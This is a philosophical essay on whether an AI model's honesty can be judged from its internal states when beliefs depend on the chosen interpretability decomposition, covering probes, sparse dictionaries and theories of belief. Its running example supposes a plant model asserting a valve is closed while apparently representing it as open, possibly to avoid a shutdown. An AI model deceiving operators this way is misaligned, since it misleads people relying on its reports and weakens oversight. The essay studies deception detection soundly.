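# Honesty in AI models when belief states depend on the chosen decomposition

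## Belief, honesty and the parts of a neural network

In the sense most common in AI safety research, an AI model is honest if it asserts only what it believes. This definition relies on the word "believes", which comes from ordinary talk about people. A language model is an artificial neural network, a large set of simple numerical units arranged in layers and joined by weighted connections. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of a text, then train it further to hold a conversation. To find out what a model believes, researchers often examine the numbers inside it as well as its answers. They divide those numbers into parts and try to establish what each part represents. The numbers can be divided in more than one way, so whether researchers conclude that the model believes something, and hence that it was honest, may depend on the division they choose.

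Suppose a chemical plant feeds its sensor readings to a language model, and operators question it in English. An operator asks about a drain valve, and the model answers, "The valve is closed." An engineer who has recorded the network's internal activity over many shifts finds, in the recording of that moment, a pattern that has nearly always accompanied an open valve. The pattern might be a belief that the valve is open, in which case the model is asserting the opposite of what it believes. It might instead be a trace of a related quantity, such as the flow in the pipe, or an artefact of how the engineer grouped the numbers in the recording.

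### Honesty, truthfulness and lying

*Truthful AI* (2021), a long paper on standards for AI speech, gives three properties the same logical form. With S ranging over statements:

$$\text{Honest}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$
$$\text{Truthful}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$
$$\text{Undeluded}: \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

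An honest system whose beliefs are all true is therefore truthful, since whatever it states it believes and whatever it believes is so. The reverse fails, because a system can state truths it does not believe. (A system that never states anything is trivially honest and truthful, so silence is the cheapest way to comply.) Suppose the valve model asserts "the valve is closed" in four different situations:

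| The valve is | The model believes it is | Honest? | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | closed | yes | yes |
| open | closed | yes | no |
| open | open | no | no |
| closed | open | no | yes |

An accuracy test compares the answer with the state of the valve, so it gives the second and third rows the same score. Only the belief column separates an honest mistake from dishonesty. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and controlling what networks represent, sorts failures of truthfulness into capability failures and dishonesty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction, but adds that honesty is operationally undefined where researchers have no insight into what, if anything, a model takes to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to fill in the belief column without looking inside the network. It pairs a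 neutral prompt, meant to elicit the model's belief, with one that pressures the model to deceive, and checks whether the answers conflict.

Lying requires more than a mismatch between statement and belief. James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four conditions for lying on the traditional definition: a person makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be in the cemetery. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, so he belongs in the fourth row of the table.

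The conditions also separate lies from cases that look like them. A speaker who is mistaken doesn't believe the statement is false. Novelists and actors say many things they believe are false, but ordinarily don't intend anyone to accept them. The same is true of a model that plays a careless supervisor in a training exercise when its script has it say "the valve is closed". A statement can also mislead without being a lie. "The valve was closed at the last inspection" may be true, believed and thoroughly misleading, and philosophers class that as deception or attempted deception. The intention condition is disputed. *Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers have argued that lying does not require an intention to deceive.

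*Truthful AI* defines honesty in terms of belief but not intention, which makes it easier to apply to a machine than the notion of lying. Honesty is also stricter than a ban on lying in one respect. A system that asserts that the valve is closed, with no belief either way, violates this definition of honesty because it states something it does not believe, but it does not lie because it does not believe the statement is false. A model would therefore not count as honest by default if there turned out to be no fact about what it believes.

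An honest system can still be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats honesty as the accurate report of an agent's beliefs, and represents those beliefs as a causal model of the agent's environment. In one example, a weather-reporting agent's wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A capable agent that learns of the fault stops repeating the reading and answers from its prior expectation or from the other measurements. That answer may be wrong, but giving it is honest if it is the agent's own best guess.

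Some researchers use "honesty" more broadly. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) requires an honest model to know what it knows and to express this faithfully. It also cites a proposal that an honest model can put into words everything its internal states represent. Under that proposal, the valve model could fail to be honest without asserting anything, just by being unable to report the state of the valve. Honesty would also depend even more heavily on a list of what the internal states represent.

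### Vehicles and contents

Suppose a tag on a valve has the word OPEN written on it. The ink marks are a vehicle, and their content is what they represent, that the valve is open. A green lamp could have the same content, or it could mean "closed" at a plant with a different convention. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to neural networks, where a vehicle is an aspect of the network's internal activity whose function is to encode a condition outside the network. They note that researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for the vehicle and sometimes for the content. "The model has an open-valve feature" can mean that some part of the network has the function of representing open valves, or merely that open valves are among the things the network represents.

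The tag has its meaning by convention. No convention gives content to the activity inside a network, so something else has to determine that content. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that naturalistic theories have converged on two conditions. Under the information condition, an internal state must reliably carry information about the thing it represents. Under the use condition, that information must guide what the system goes on to do.

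Correlation alone does not settle what a state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why with an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when poor light makes a horse look like one. A purely causal theory gives no reason to say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, rather than that it represents dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and is always right. The engineer's pattern has the same problem. Suppose it occurs when valves are open and also, occasionally, when a flow meter is faulty. The pattern is sometimes wrong if it means "the valve is open", but always right if it means "the valve is open or the meter is faulty". Theorists usually answer by appealing to function, and say that a state represents what evolution, learning or design selected it to track. To apply that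 answer, one must already have picked out the state whose function is in question.

### Vectors, probes and dictionaries

When a language model processes text, each layer holds a list of numbers for every token (a word or a fragment of one). That list is an activation vector. Real ones have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the idea:

$$h = (1.2,\ 1.6)$$

Read each entry as the activity of one neuron.

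A direction is a fixed pattern across the entries, for instance d = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product measures how far h extends along d by multiplying matching entries and adding the results: 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.0. A widely held hypothesis is that networks encode many concepts as directions and combine them by adding vectors. In an example from *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), the representation of a pink elephant is the sum of one vector for "pink" and one for "elephant".

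A linear probe is a weighted sum with a threshold. The engineer collects activation vectors for which she knows the valve's true position, and fits the weights so that the sum is high when the valve was open. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 1.5, the vector h scores 2.0 and the probe returns "open".

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the vector. To show that the network uses it, researchers intervene. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on transcripts of the board game Othello and found that probes could recover the board position from its activations. When experimenters altered an activation pattern so that it encoded a white tile on a square instead of a black one, the network's moves changed to suit the white tile. The equivalent for the valve model would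 be to shift h toward "closed" and see whether its advice about filling the tank changes. Without an intervention, a probe can easily mislead. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, found that probes trained to pick out true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those same statements.

Dictionaries exist because of superposition, in which a layer of n dimensions represents many more than n features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Templeton and colleagues first published in 2024, uses the term in this sense. Suppose the two-entry network has to track a pump and an alarm as well as the valve. It can give the pump the direction (1, 0) and the alarm the direction (0, 1), but two dimensions have no room for a third direction perpendicular to both. If the valve takes (0.6, 0.8), it overlaps with both. A strong pump signal alone, say (3, 0), now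 scores 1.8 on the valve probe, which returns "open" although the valve has contributed nothing. Better weights cannot fully fix this, because the only weights that give zero for both the pump and the alarm are (0, 0). In thousands of dimensions, a network can use nearly perpendicular directions, which reduces the interference. But single neurons then respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) observes that this obscures what any one neuron means.

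A sparse dictionary is a list of directions, usually far longer than the vector, together with a rule that rebuilds each activation vector from only a few of them. Researchers learn one by training a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that encodes the vector as a list made up mostly of zeros and then decodes it again. With the entries pump, alarm and valve in that order, h becomes

$$(0,\ 0,\ 2), \quad \text{since } 2 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.2,\ 1.6).$$

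The same vector also equals 1.2 times the pump direction plus 1.6 times the alarm direction. The dictionary represents it as "valve" because the method is designed to favor sparsity, and one entry is sparser than two. The network itself may or may not use that decomposition.

Chalmers describes the largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity* as having 34 million units, of which only about a hundred are active at a time, for a layer of Claude 3 Sonnet that he puts at over 10,000 dimensions. Claude itself interpreted the units, and just under half seemed interpretable. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, though other bridges could also activate it. When the researchers amplified this unit, the model kept talking about the bridge, so the unit met versions of both the information condition and the use condition.

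A decomposition is a way of dividing a network's activations or weights into parts treated as meaningful, and a unit is one of those parts. The two neurons form one decomposition of h, in which both units are active and neither is specific to the valve. The dictionary forms another, in which the only active unit is labeled "valve open".

### From concepts to beliefs

Even a well-labelled unit is not a belief. Chalmers separates conceptual interpretability, which finds the concepts a system uses, from propositional interpretability, which explains a system in terms of propositional attitudes. These are attitudes such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence towards a proposition such as *the valve is open*. Knowing which concepts are active does not settle which proposition the system represents, because units for "valve" and "open" might be active together when the valve is open, or when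 the valve is closed and a hatch is open. A system that represents the whole proposition might believe it, aim to make it true, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and only the belief would make the valve model's answer dishonest.

Chalmers proposes thought logging as a goal for the field, meaning a system that takes the computational facts about a model and produces a running list of its attitudes. An entry for the valve model might read "judges, with confidence 0.9, that the drain valve is open". He regards existing methods as partial steps. Probes can target whole propositions, but researchers need a separate probe for each one and must know the true answers to train it. Dictionaries are open-ended but yield mainly concepts. He sees some promise in work by Feng and colleagues, who train one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to determine which name the network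 has bound to which country. They then combine the results into propositions such as *Greg lives in Italy*.

Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, which it would encode in its weights. The valve model would have a standing belief that chlorine is toxic and an active one, if it is a belief at all, that this valve is open tonight. For readers who doubt that a machine without a mind can believe anything, he offers "generalized" propositional attitudes, which require only that a system have something like models and goals, so even a thermostat has them. This avoids the dispute about minds, but one still has to say what makes it the case that the system's model represents the valve as open.

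### Three accounts of belief

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Belief* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) surveys the main philosophical accounts of belief. Three of them imply different ways to investigate the valve model.

Representationalists hold that to believe p is, in central cases, to have an internal representation with the content p that plays the right role. The representation must be available for inference and for deciding what to do, not merely present somewhere in the system. So the valve model needs a representation whose content is that the valve is open, and this representation should lead it to expect the tank level to fall, say, or to advise against refilling. On Fodor's version, the representation resembles a sentence in an internal language. Other representationalists compare it to a map, and the difference is important for networks. A map can show that a river is north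 of a mountain without having a separate part for that fact, and moving the mountain changes many represented facts at once. A representationalist therefore need not expect a network to have a valve unit, although much interpretability research looks for one.

According to dispositionalism, what a system believes depends on what it is prone to do, and its internal structure is incidental. Schwitzgebel's example is Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States, practises tax law and follows football. Nobody knows what is inside his head, yet it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. On this account, the valve model believes the valve is open if it would answer "open" in suitable conditions, draw the right conclusions, and treat a steady tank level as surprising. Its answer to the operator is evidence against the belief but does not rule it out, because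 people conceal their opinions. A Muscovite who privately thought Stalin's purges wrong in 1937 had good reason not to say so. Many current dispositionalists also count private dispositions, such as a tendency to draw a conclusion silently, so some of them would consider the engineer's recording relevant.

Interpretationism also looks to patterns of behaviour, but asks which attribution of beliefs and desires makes best sense of them. Daniel Dennett contrasts three ways of predicting a system: from physics, from the functions of its parts, and from the "intentional stance", which assigns it beliefs and desires and assumes that it will act rationally on them. If someone boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions, attributing to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming reveals a pattern that a purely physical description would leave out. On Dennett's view, having the belief consists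 only in being interpretable in this way. The valve model believes the valve is open if attributing that belief to it, perhaps together with a goal such as avoiding a shutdown, makes better sense of its behaviour than attributing to it a belief in its own answer. Dennett and Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, both accept that two incompatible interpretations may do equally well, in which case there may be no fact about whether the subject believes p.

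*Truthful AI* takes no strong position among such theories, but it does describe what a good procedure for ascribing beliefs should achieve. The beliefs should predict the system's behaviour in situations where it acts competently, and they should correspond naturally to the computations that cause that behaviour. The prediction requirement would suit Dennett. To apply the correspondence requirement, an investigator has to look inside the network and decide what counts as a natural correspondence. This is easy if a network has one correct set of parts, an assumption that Williams and colleagues call the One True Decomposition. They reject it as a default, partly because sparse autoencoders yield finer or coarser units depending on the experimenter's choices, and partly because biologists explain an organism at the level of organs, cells or molecules without supposing that one of these levels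 is the real one.

That pluralism is harmless when we want to explain how an organism works, because an account of its cells does not contradict an account of its organs. It is harder to accept when we accuse a model of dishonesty. The operator wants to know whether the model told her something it did not believe. The engineer's evidence is a vector that has a unit for the open valve under one decomposition, and units for a running pump and a sounding alarm under another. If the parts depend on the decomposition, what makes it true that the model believes the valve is open?

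## The argument that internal-state criteria fail, premise by premise

One answer is that sometimes nothing does. The argument for that answer has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model is dishonest when, and only when, it has an internal state that is the belief that p and it asserts not-p.
2. Such states are vehicles, and vehicles exist only relative to a decomposition.
3. Several decompositions are acceptable, and none of them is privileged.
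4. In some cases that matter, acceptable decompositions disagree about whether the belief that p is there.
5. So in those cases, nothing settles whether the model lied.

A decomposition is acceptable if it meets stated standards of accuracy, simplicity and fit with how the network behaves when experimenters intervene on it. A privileged decomposition would be the only correct one, and the others would be mistaken or merely convenient.

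The conclusion depends on the words "and only when". If a model could also be dishonest in some other way, such as through a pattern of conduct, there would still be grounds for judging its honesty even when the facts about its internal states don't settle the question. The argument also applies to the intention to deceive, which the traditional definition of lying requires, because an intention is also an internal state with a content.

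The conclusion covers only disputed cases, where acceptable decompositions disagree about what the model believes. If every acceptable decomposition of the valve model contains the belief that the valve is open, its answer "closed" is dishonest, and the argument doesn't challenge that verdict. In a disputed case, the operator can't establish that the model was dishonest, but the developer can't defend it as honest either, because he can't show that it believed what it said.

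### Where a criterion locates the belief

Premise 1 identifies a belief with an internal state. Criteria for honesty do this in different ways, and some don't do it at all. They fall into four groups according to where they locate the belief:

| Criterion | "The valve is closed" is dishonest if |
|---|---|
| Unit-level | one particular unit, which means "the valve is open", is active when the model answers |
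| Readout-level | a function of the whole activation vector returns "represented as true" for "the valve is open" |
| Model-level | the valve is open in the picture of the plant that one should attribute to the system as a whole |
| Behavioural | the system's conduct meets a stated test, whatever is going on inside it |

A monitor that raised an alarm whenever one dictionary unit became active would apply a unit-level criterion. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether researchers who find a "deception feature" in a language model have discovered something the model really represents, or have constructed a useful fiction that helps them predict and steer it. The question applies directly to unit-level criteria, because if the belief is a unit, and one acceptable decomposition has that unit while another lacks it, then the model has the belief under the first decomposition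 but not under the second.

Truth probes are the standard readout-level example. Williams and colleagues describe two early studies, by Azaria and Mitchell and by Burns and colleagues, that recovered the truth value of statements from a model's activations. Azaria and Mitchell described their aim as extracting the model's internal belief. A linear probe takes in the whole activation vector, so its score doesn't depend on how that vector is divided into units. The argument therefore threatens the probe only if we also assume that several readouts are equally good and disagree about the case at hand.

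This assumption has some support. Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe that detects positive sentiment with 95% accuracy does not identify a unique "sentiment direction", because many other directions may work as well, and the probe may rely on something that merely accompanies sentiment. They also give BERT, an earlier language model, as a cautionary example. Linear probes could predict parts of speech from its activations with more than 97% accuracy, but Hewitt and Liang found that similar probes could also learn random labels. When Elazar and colleagues removed the information that part-of-speech probes relied on, BERT's performance as a language model hardly changed.

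A readout-level criterion therefore has to require more than accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that a state must meet the use condition to count as a belief, and Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and used interventions to test whether states meet it. Each such requirement helps defend the criterion against the argument by ruling out some readouts, which leaves fewer that could disagree.

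Model-level criteria compare an assertion with a world model that someone has attributed to the speaker. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) does this with a logic program for the prisoner in Sartre's *The Wall*. The program has a belief base that lists the prisoner's beliefs, including where he thinks his comrade is hiding, but it does not represent what in his head carries them. It checks his sincerity by comparing the content of his statement with that list, and it classifies his accidentally true answer about the cemetery as an "erroneous lie".

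Icard and colleagues could write down the belief base because they were building the example. Nobody writes one for a language model, so an investigator has to attribute one to the model. The argument applies to language models if the only way to attribute a world model is to read it off units. Without that assumption, two world models may still fit the system equally well, but that indeterminacy comes from interpretation and would remain even if networks had one correct set of parts.

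Williams and colleagues cite Tarsney's proposal for a behavioural criterion. If a model keeps giving misleading answers in contexts where users predictably misinterpret them, one may call that deception whatever the model's internal "motivations". Someone who accepts this kind of criterion rejects premise 1, and the argument then needs an independent reason to think that conduct never settles whether a model is deceptive. Williams and colleagues note the drawback that anyone who hopes to catch deception by looking inside a model needs a richer notion of deception, in which internal states matter.

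### Definition and measurement

So far I have treated each criterion as a definition of dishonesty, but researchers often use the same criteria as measurement procedures. A definition states what dishonesty consists in, while a measurement procedure is a way to find out whether it has occurred. Joshi and colleagues use two terms from statistics for this distinction. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question, and an estimator is a procedure that approximates that quantity from data.

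An engineer might hold that the valve model's belief is a fact about the whole system, and use a dictionary unit only as evidence of it. If a second dictionary lacks the unit, she can then ask which dictionary is wrong. She could ask the same of two thermometers that disagree about a tank, because the tank has a temperature whatever they read. But if she *defines* the belief as the activity of that unit, there is no further fact about which dictionary is right.

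A definition can be clear even if no one can check from outside whether it is met. Icard and colleagues give the example of FIPA-ACL, a standard language for messages between software agents. Under its rules, an agent that informs another of something must believe it to be true. Critics objected that an outside observer can't verify private mental states, and some rewrote the rules in terms of public commitments. That may be sensible for a protocol, but the difficulty of verifying a belief doesn't show that there is no fact about what the sender believes.

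However, treating units as evidence requires an account of belief that doesn't depend on them. The thermometer comparison works because physicists can say what temperature is without mentioning thermometers. If an engineer who says her dictionaries are only instruments can say no more than that the model believes what her best dictionary shows it to believe, then the unit is part of her definition of belief.

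### Must a belief be a separate part?

Philosophers debated a close relative of premise 1 when neural networks were tiny. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if certain network models of human memory are correct, then people do not have beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* describes this as the most widely debated argument from connectionism, the project of explaining the mind with neural networks, to eliminativism about beliefs, the view that there are none.

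The argument's first premise is that everyday psychology is committed to propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are functionally discrete states that have content and that cause other beliefs and, in the end, behaviour. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. On the everyday view, there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

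They then trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false). Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also judged some new propositions correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales". But no part of it stored the proposition that dogs have fur, because each weight helped to encode many propositions. A second network, trained on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs", had different weights throughout, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the additional belief. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition helped to cause a particular answer.

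Ramsey and colleagues argued that a network has no parts fit to be beliefs, whereas the engineer at the chemical plant has too many candidates. Both arguments assume that a belief has to be a separate part. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone discovered a hidden system of discrete encoding in networks like theirs, but they put the burden of proof on the critic. Sparse dictionaries are the closest thing to such a discovery so far, but they yield mostly concepts, not whole propositions.

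Some critics at the time suggested that the belief was the pattern of activity in the hidden units. When the first network received "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last. Someone may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking of it, but an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing that input. This reply is much weaker when the issue is honesty. The operator is asking about the valve tonight, and a state that lasted only as long as the answer would be enough to make the answer dishonest.

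Other critics proposed that a lasting belief is a disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that the dispositions of such a network are functionally inseparable, so nothing corresponds to one being at work while another is idle. They thought that everyday psychology requires that distinction in Clouseau's case.

According to Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?*, Andy Clark replied that a belief can be a cause without being a separate part. A belief caused an action if the agent would not have performed the action without it. Suppose a man sees a car crash and dials 999. He would not have dialled without the belief that there was a crash, but he would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. So only the belief about the crash was a cause, however thoroughly his brain mixes the two together.

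Stich objects that this test fails when an outcome has a backup cause. Suppose Clouseau actually inferred the butler's guilt from his belief about the train. If he had lacked that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. By Clark's test the train belief was not a cause, although we supposed it was. I think this objection is sound, but it does little to weaken a criterion of honesty. To decide whether Clouseau is honest when he says "the butler is lying", we need to know whether he believes it, not which of his other beliefs led him to it.

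Clark's test has a different problem when we apply it to a network. To use it, we must specify a change that removes the belief that the valve is open and leaves everything else alone. But an edit to the activations that removes "valve open" under one decomposition may remove something else under another. Changing the world instead of the network avoids this problem, as in Stich's version of Clark's example, which uses the condition "if I hadn't seen the crash". The engineer could likewise feed the model the readings of a closed valve and see whether its advice changes, which requires no decomposition. However, that test shows how the model responds to valve readings in general, and it may miss a belief that the model holds on this occasion for some other reason.

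Stich also mentions a shorter reply, which is to accept the instrumentalism that Dennett often seems to endorse. On that view, if a creature behaves appropriately, no discovery about its internal mechanism could show that it lacks beliefs. This reply rejects an assumption behind both Ramsey and colleagues' argument and the unit-level criterion.

In the same paper, Stich came to doubt that eliminativism about beliefs is either true or false. Suppose everyday psychology is badly wrong about the states we call beliefs. We could conclude that beliefs don't exist, as we did with phlogiston, or that they exist but we were wrong about their nature, as we did with the planets when Copernicus corrected Ptolemy. Stich suspects that no correct theory of reference settles which conclusion to draw. If he is right, the word "belief" is a second source of indeterminacy. Even if every acceptable decomposition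 of the valve model contained the same state, it might be unsettled whether that state is a belief. A safety researcher can deal with this indeterminacy by stipulating what "belief" means, but stipulation does not help if the decompositions contain different states.

### Do networks have joints?

Premise 2 states that vehicles exist only relative to a decomposition. The argument works only if this means that whether a vehicle exists at all depends on how the network is divided into parts. The premise could also mean that nobody can identify a vehicle without some scheme for dividing the network. This weaker claim is true, but it doesn't undermine internal-state criteria, because a vehicle could still exist independently of the scheme, just as a ship has a location even though nobody can state it without a coordinate system.

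The stronger claim is doubtful if the vehicle can be the whole state of the network. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. In a fine-grained model such as a linear regression, nearly every variable stands for something in the world. Other models are highly idealized. A lattice gas automaton, for example, is a grid of points with simple update rules that physicists have used to simulate fluids. It reproduces the large-scale flow, although many of its features, such as the empty stretches between grid points, correspond to nothing in a real fluid. Duede argues that deep learning models are also highly idealized. Their inputs and outputs stand for things, but he thinks we have no general warrant for assigning meanings to their individual units, weights or layers.

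If Duede is right, a network could represent the valve as open although no part of it does. Unit-level criteria would then fail even without a comparison of two decompositions, but whole-state criteria would survive. However, Duede is discussing whether a network resembles its target in the way a scientific model does. He considers it trivially true that networks have representations in the neuroscientific sense, meaning internal states that have a function in guiding behaviour. That is closer to the sense of "vehicle" used in this argument. He also wrote before the largest sparse dictionaries appeared, and he claims only that the evidence does not justify fine-grained interpretations, not that units lack meaning.

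Premise 3 has more direct support from Williams and colleagues, who argue against the One True Decomposition. They add that assuming it affects how researchers interpret their results. When a larger dictionary splits one unit into several, researchers looking for a network's "true" features tend to see the split as a defect of the method, but without the assumption it may not be one.

They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientific understanding often requires several models, which may cut across one another and suit different aims. One decomposition might be best for controlling a network's outputs and another for detecting deception. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by whether it matches a unique real structure in the network.

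This is not enough to support the argument, for two reasons. First, levels that nest inside each other do not conflict, so the existence of many levels is no evidence that acceptable decompositions contradict one another. Only decompositions that cut across each other could do that. Second, a pluralist who ranks decompositions by purpose may still have a best one for each purpose. If one decomposition is best for detecting deception, we should use it to judge honesty, and premise 3 fails in the only sense that matters here.

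The pluralist may answer that we can't find out which decomposition best detects deception unless we already know, in some cases, whether the model was deceiving anyone. That is true, but researchers can construct such cases, for example by instructing a model to deny a fact that it otherwise states and uses correctly. A ranking of decompositions based on these clear cases would be evidence, though weaker evidence about cases like the valve, where nobody told the model to lie and nobody knows in advance whether it was deceiving anyone.

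Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) start from the opposite position in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ask how best to carve a neural network "at its joints", and they treat the failure of existing methods as a reason to look for better ones. They reject neurons and attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, because they have mixed meanings, and whole layers because they are too coarse. Older statistical methods can't find more directions than a layer has dimensions. Sparse dictionaries can, but they have many faults.

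There are good reasons to expect networks to have natural divisions. Networks succeed on cases they have never seen, and Sharkey and colleagues trace this kind of interpretability research to the hypothesis that networks do so by reusing the same computation in many cases. A step that a network reuses is a good candidate for a real part of it. Sharkey and colleagues also cite a small network that learned modular addition, the kind we do on a clock face. Researchers had to take the network apart to discover that it used a Fourier transform, which converts numbers into combinations of waves. It would be strange to call that finding one optional way of dividing up the network, since a rival description would have to explain the same results as well as the Fourier account does.

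The faults of sparse dictionaries also help the defender of joints, because researchers detect many of them by comparing the dictionary with the network. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. In GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, reconstructions reduced performance by 10% when the dictionary came from task-specific data and by 40% when it came from the full range of text. Two decompositions with errors that large may disagree simply because both are bad. On this view, premise 3 looks plausible today only because researchers accept such poor decompositions.

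Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the field also has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature, and that superposition may turn out to be a useful idea rather than a fundamental truth. Attempts to ground the field in theories of causality have not yet produced a canonical set of parts. Sharkey and colleagues hope that a theory of why networks generalize will supply one. They also hope to train networks that come "pre-carved", although most attempts so far to make activations interpretable from the start have reduced performance, and superposition has still returned. If this approach succeeded, premise 3 would be false of those networks even if it were true of today's, so its truth depends on the network and, in principle, on how its developer trains it.

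### Not knowing the answer and there being none

Even if two decompositions of the valve model both look acceptable and nobody can say which is right, one of them could still be right. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetized and one not. Someone who looks at them, weighs them or picks them up will find no difference, but a magnet reveals the difference that was already there.

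Interpretability research has many cases of this kind. Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of examples in which some concepts have changed. If sentiment and topic always change together in those examples, the method can't separate them, and what it recovers is neither one. Something similar could happen at the plant if the pump was running in every recording in which the valve was open. No analysis of those recordings could then tell a valve direction from a pump direction. The gap in the data explains this without a theory of indeterminacy, and to fill it the engineer needs recordings from a shift when the valve was open and the pump was off.

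The choice between Cartesian and polar coordinates, by contrast, has no right answer. A map-maker can give a point's position as distances east and north or as a distance and an angle, and no experiment could show that one of these is the real position. The argument requires decompositions to be like coordinates and not like the iron filings, because if one decomposition is right, the valve model either believed that the valve was open or did not, and the engineer is merely uncertain which.

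The coordinate example also shows why this is not enough. The two coordinate systems never disagree about whether the point is inside the fence.

### Disagreement about the belief itself

Velocity is the standard example of a relative quantity. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track, and neither figure is her real velocity. This causes no trouble in physics because observers who use different frames still agree on many other facts. In classical mechanics they agree on the difference between her velocity and another passenger's, and on whether she walks into the door. Physicists call quantities that are the same in every frame invariants.

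A person could accept that vehicles are relative to a decomposition and that no decomposition is privileged, and still hold that there is a fact about whether the model lied. The division into units might be like velocity, which varies with the frame of reference, and the verdict like a collision, which occurs in every frame. The argument therefore depends on premise 4, without which the other premises establish only that researchers can describe the same belief in several ways.

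Joshi and colleagues defend a general position of this sort. They point out that results in their area usually recover a class of equivalent lists of hidden variables, and the structure those lists share, rather than one true list. On a structuralist reading, that shared structure is what we know about the system. For instance, the sparse shift autoencoder recovers concepts only up to their order and scale. If one researcher lists the valve unit first and another lists it ninth with all its values doubled, they don't disagree about the valve.

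The comparison with physics is weak in one respect. Physicists have an exact rule for converting velocities between frames, and they can use it to prove which quantities are invariant. Nobody has a general rule for converting one acceptable decomposition of a language model into another, and an exact rule is unlikely because dictionaries give only approximate reconstructions. So we can't deduce whether beliefs are invariant, and have to compare decompositions to find out.

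Decompositions can differ in several ways, and most of these differences don't support premise 4. Suppose a small dictionary has one unit for "the drain valve is open", and a larger one has two units, "the drain valve is open during filling" and "the drain valve is open during cleaning". Any of these three units, when active, represents the drain valve as open, so both dictionaries lead to the same verdict on the model's answer.

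Differences in grain matter more if the coarser unit means only "some valve is open", because the smaller dictionary then doesn't settle whether the model represents the *drain* valve as open. The two dictionaries still don't contradict each other, and an engineer who has both would be right to rely on the larger one for this question.

Decompositions can also differ over how belief-like a state is. Herrmann and Levinstein, whose work Williams and colleagues discuss, propose four criteria for a representation to count as a belief, and hold that a representation can meet them to varying degrees. One decomposition might make the valve state look strongly belief-like and another only moderately so. They disagree about whether it is a belief only if we set the threshold for belief between the two. People often half believe things, and an operator might reasonably accept that a model half believed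 a claim about the valve. Premise 4 is limited to "cases that matter" partly to exclude such disagreements.

The argument requires two decompositions that disagree about content. Under one, the network contains a state that means "the valve is open". Under the other, the same activity means that the pump is running and an alarm is sounding, and nothing in it is about the valve. Describing the activity in more or less detail does not reconcile the two, and they disagree about whether the model believes the valve is open at all.

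A defender of a determinate verdict can still reply that believing the valve is open should make some difference to what the model does. If the two decompositions predict different results for some intervention, the experimenter can run it and reject the decomposition that predicted wrongly, so the verdict was unknown rather than indeterminate. If they predict the same result for every possible intervention, they seem to disagree only about the labels on the units.

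I find this reply strong but not conclusive. Acceptable decompositions only have to fit the network's behaviour within some tolerance, and each will get some interventions wrong. If one predicts the model's advice about the tank slightly better and another better predicts its handling of alarms, no experiment will show that either is simply correct. Even decompositions that agree about behaviour may disagree about belief, because an interpreter can often explain the same conduct by different combinations of beliefs and goals. This is why Dennett and Davidson accepted that two incompatible interpretations may do equally well.

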